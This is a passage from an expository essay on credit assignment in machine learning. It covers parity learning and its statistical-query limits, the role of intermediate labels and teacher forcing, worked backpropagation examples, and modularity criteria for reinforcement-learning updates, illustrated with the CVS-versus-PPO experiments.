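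The limit covers only gradients averaged over all the data, as Wies, Levine and Shashua note in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). Updates based on a few examples at a time can learn parities efficiently if someone designs the network's initial weights for the purpose. Ordinary networks can also learn parities with few hidden bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022) found that a variety of networks did so in about n^O(k) steps for *k* hidden bits among *n*, close to the statistical-query limit. Their accuracy stayed flat and then rose abruptly, although they had been strengthening the right solution all along. With 50 bits there are only 19,600 sets of three, so search by averages is practical for three hidden bits but not for ten.

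### Solving for the hidden bits

A learner that looks at individual examples can avoid this limit. Let sⱼ be 1 if bit *j* is one of the hidden bits and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives an equation

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₅₀x₅₀ = y (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters.

Take a smaller case with three bits. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0, the equations are

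s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, since −1 and 1 are both odd. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The hidden bits are the first and the third.

With 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the answer with more than 99.9% probability. The standard procedure, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of 50³, or 125,000, operations. It subtracts one example from another, which no average over examples can do.

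The procedure needs correct labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, an equation that combines 25 examples is correct only 50.2% of the time. However, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes an efficient algorithm that can learn a family of parities over a small part of the input even from noisy labels, although no efficient statistical-query method can learn that family.

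Dietterich and Buchanan anticipated this kind of solution when they noted in a footnote that a new description of a problem may reveal a simpler structure. In ordinary arithmetic, any two hidden bits have an interaction of 2 or −2 when the others are fixed. Both numbers are even, so in arithmetic mod 2 the interaction is zero and the label is an exact sum of terms for single bits.

This makes the hidden bits easy to find, but it doesn't let us credit any one of them with a good result. If the label is a score to be raised, turning on a hidden bit raises the score when the other hidden bits have an even sum and lowers it when they have an odd sum. Knowing which bits matter is still useful, because a designer who can set the bits needs to coordinate only ten of them and can ignore the other 40.

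### Labels for intermediate results

Another way to make parity easy is to label the steps of its calculation. If the hidden bits are a, b, c and so on, the first label is the parity of a and b, the second is the parity of that result and c, and the ninth is the answer.

Each label is now the parity of two earlier values. There are 1,225 possible pairs for the first label and 1,653 for the ninth, because the previous eight labels are also candidates. The nine steps have 12,909 candidates in total, compared with 10.3 billion for the whole problem. A wrong pair matches a label only half the time, so 30 random examples almost certainly eliminate every wrong pair.

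Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can learn parity efficiently from such labels. They used teacher forcing, which means that during training the network receives the correct result of each step before it predicts the next. The network relies on its own earlier results once it is in use, and the probability of a wrong final answer is then at most the sum of the error rates for the separate steps. For example, nine steps with error rates of 1% give a wrong answer at most 9% of the time.

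They also trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base on parities in which half the input bits counted. With 32 input bits and no intermediate labels, it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. With the labels, it learned the task easily.

Kim and Suzuki explain how the gradient identifies the right pair. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the parity of two bits is their product. Multiplying the label by both bits of the right pair therefore gives 1 in every example. For a wrong pair, the products are random, and their average over 10,000 examples is typically about 0.01 in size, so the right pair stands out. In a simplified transformer with teacher forcing, a single suitably scaled update is enough to learn every step.

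They also trained models without teacher forcing, on a problem with 32 hidden bits among 64. A model trained only on final answers learned nothing. Another had labels for every step but worked from its own earlier outputs. It improved on some steps, but its final answers never improved, because mistakes in the early steps made the later steps useless. Teacher forcing fixed this, and so did a filter that blocked the later steps until the earlier results contained useful information. With the filter, the model learned one level at a time.

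More recent papers look at what kind of help is necessary:

- **Order.** *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained a transformer on parities of up to 90 hidden bits among 100. If every example worked through the bits in the same order, the number of examples it needed hardly depended on the number of hidden bits. If the order varied between examples, that number grew almost in proportion to the number of hidden bits.
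- **Partial solutions.** *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a chain of parities in which the model earns a reward only if the whole chain is valid. A model that guessed 20 such values would succeed about once in a million attempts. If it sees the first 19, it has to guess only one.
- **Written steps.** *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer trained in stages can learn to do the steps inside its layers. For 32 hidden bits, it needs five layers and five stages. The intermediate labels are still necessary during training.

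Labels may help even when the relevant bits are not hidden. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers the parity of all the input bits, so there is only one possible set of relevant bits and the counting argument for statistical queries does not apply. It proves a good learning guarantee for a transformer with intermediate steps and a much weaker one without them. A weaker guarantee does not prove that learning is harder, but the paper also cites work showing that transformers have trouble with this task because of their architecture.

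### Whether factorable means learnable

The results on parity contradict a simple version of Dietterich and Buchanan's equivalence. No smaller set of bits earns partial credit from the label, yet 60 correct examples are enough to learn parity. So a problem can be learnable even if its performance standard does not factor into nearly independent parts.

The converse also fails if a common assumption in cryptography is correct, because a good factoring can exist that no efficient learner can find from the available data. Any calculation that a computer can do efficiently splits into simple logical operations, each with a few inputs. Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn any such calculation if it has a label for the result of every operation. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) cites later work with similar conclusions. But under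 the cryptographic assumption, some of these calculations are impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and final answers alone.

Whether a problem is learnable depends on whether the learner can find a useful description of it with the data and computing time it has. That in turn depends on whether the learner sees individual examples or only averages, whether the labels contain errors, and whether it can experiment or get labels for intermediate steps. Requiring only that the problem factor under some description would make the condition too easy to meet, because describing each input by its correct label leaves nothing to factor.

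Intermediate labels are powerful, but supplying them requires knowing the steps. For parity, Wies and colleagues used a number of labels proportional to the number of bits, and they left open whether a fixed number could provide a similar advantage.

### Credit from gradients

Neural networks often learn without intermediate labels or a factoring of the standard. Backpropagation assigns credit to each weight by calculating how a very small change in that weight would affect the error. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes backpropagation as a correct version of what Holland was trying to do with rules that passed rewards back along a chain.

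Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by a weight w₁ to get *u*, then multiplies *u* by w₂ to get its output *y*. The error is E = ½(y − t)², where *t* is the target. The chain rule gives

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t) × u

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x.

If x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and t = 10, the output is 6 and the error is 8. The derivatives are −12 for w₁ and −8 for w₂, so increasing either weight reduces the error. In a large network, one backward pass through the calculation gives the derivatives for all the weights, whereas changing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each.

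Each derivative measures how the error changes when one weight changes and the others stay the same, but training changes all the weights at once. Gradient descent changes each weight by its derivative times a step size, in the direction that reduces the error.

| Step size | Error if only w₁ changes | Error if only w₂ changes | Error if both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.62 | 7.37 | 6.02 |
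| 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 17.76 |

With the small step, the improvements from each change alone add up to 2.00, and making both changes gives an improvement of 1.98. With the large step, either change alone removes most of the error, but making both more than doubles it.

The second-order approximation shows where the difference comes from. If each weight wᵢ changes by δᵢ, the error changes by about

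Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where gᵢ is the derivative for weight *i*, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²E/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, and the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. The entries Hᵢⱼ for different weights lie off the diagonal of the matrix H. For small changes, Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ is approximately the interaction from the four-score test. These are the terms that simultaneous updates ignore when they treat each derivative as a separate instruction.

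Halving the step size halves the first-order terms and divides the interactions by four. Any smooth standard is therefore nearly additive for small enough changes, and gradient descent uses this without needing a factoring that holds everywhere. But it must keep recalculating the derivatives, because the credit it assigns is valid only near the current weights. Calculating all the interactions instead is rarely practical. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters, which form more than 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

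Small steps do not help if the first-order terms are zero. Suppose the two meeting programs choose Monday with probabilities *p* and *q*. Their expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to *p* is 2q − 1. If both probabilities are one half, neither program can improve the score by changing alone. If both raise their probability to 0.6, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.52, entirely because of the interaction. A small random difference at the start is enough for two programs to begin improving, but with ten bits the first-order signal is far weaker.

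### Keeping feedback to different decisions separate

Gradients can also change decisions that were already right. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a restaurant that gets complaints about contaminated meat. The complaints should change the decision to add the meat, but not the decision to heat the tortillas.

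Chang and colleagues' modularity criterion tests whether a learning algorithm can keep the feedback to different decisions separate. Ideally, given what happened in a run and the program's current state, the update to one decision contains no information about the update to another. Nobody can calculate this directly in general, so they draw the algorithm as a causal graph and look for hidden quantities that affect more than one update. This check requires no training because the designer already knows how the algorithm works.

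| Type of algorithm | Meets the criterion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, such as PPO | No | The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so their updates share a term |
| Learning from rewards over several steps | No | Updates to different decisions share a sum of later rewards |
| Learning from one step at a time, such as Q-learning | Yes, if no two steps lead to the same state | Each update uses only the next reward and the estimated value of the next state |

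The decisions are fully modular only if the parts of the program that evaluate different actions also have separate weights. A table of values meets this condition, but the usual neural-network version of Q-learning does not.

The modularity criterion applies to the algorithm's updates and does not show whether the decisions interact in the task itself. It also differs from alignment. For the traveller on a grid, the sum of all later rewards was an aligned local standard, but learning from that sum fails the criterion because decisions along the route share later rewards.

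Chang and colleagues tested whether modular algorithms adapt faster when only one decision has to change. In one task, the program learned to take actions A, B and C in order, then had to replace C with D. They compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with the cloned Vickrey society (CVS), in which a separate bidder for each action bids its estimate of that action's value, and the program takes the action with the highest bid. The two methods learned the original task about equally fast, but PPO took 13.9 times as long as CVS to adapt to the change. Kaushik, Levine and colleagues describe this figure as an average in a talk on the work.

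The figure applies to only one of the nine changes that Chang and colleagues tested. They did ten runs of each, and CVS adapted faster in all nine. In the three-action task, its advantage was greater when the changed decision came later. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than CVS. According to its records, it unlearned the first two actions, which were still correct, and then had to relearn them, which may explain the delay.

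Another experiment was less favourable to the theory. The programs learned one task, then a second that required different actions, then the first again. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but PPO with separate networks did about as well as CVS. Separate weights seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting, even though the updates still shared a term. All these tasks involved only two or three decisions, so the results do not show how much modular feedback would help in a large system.
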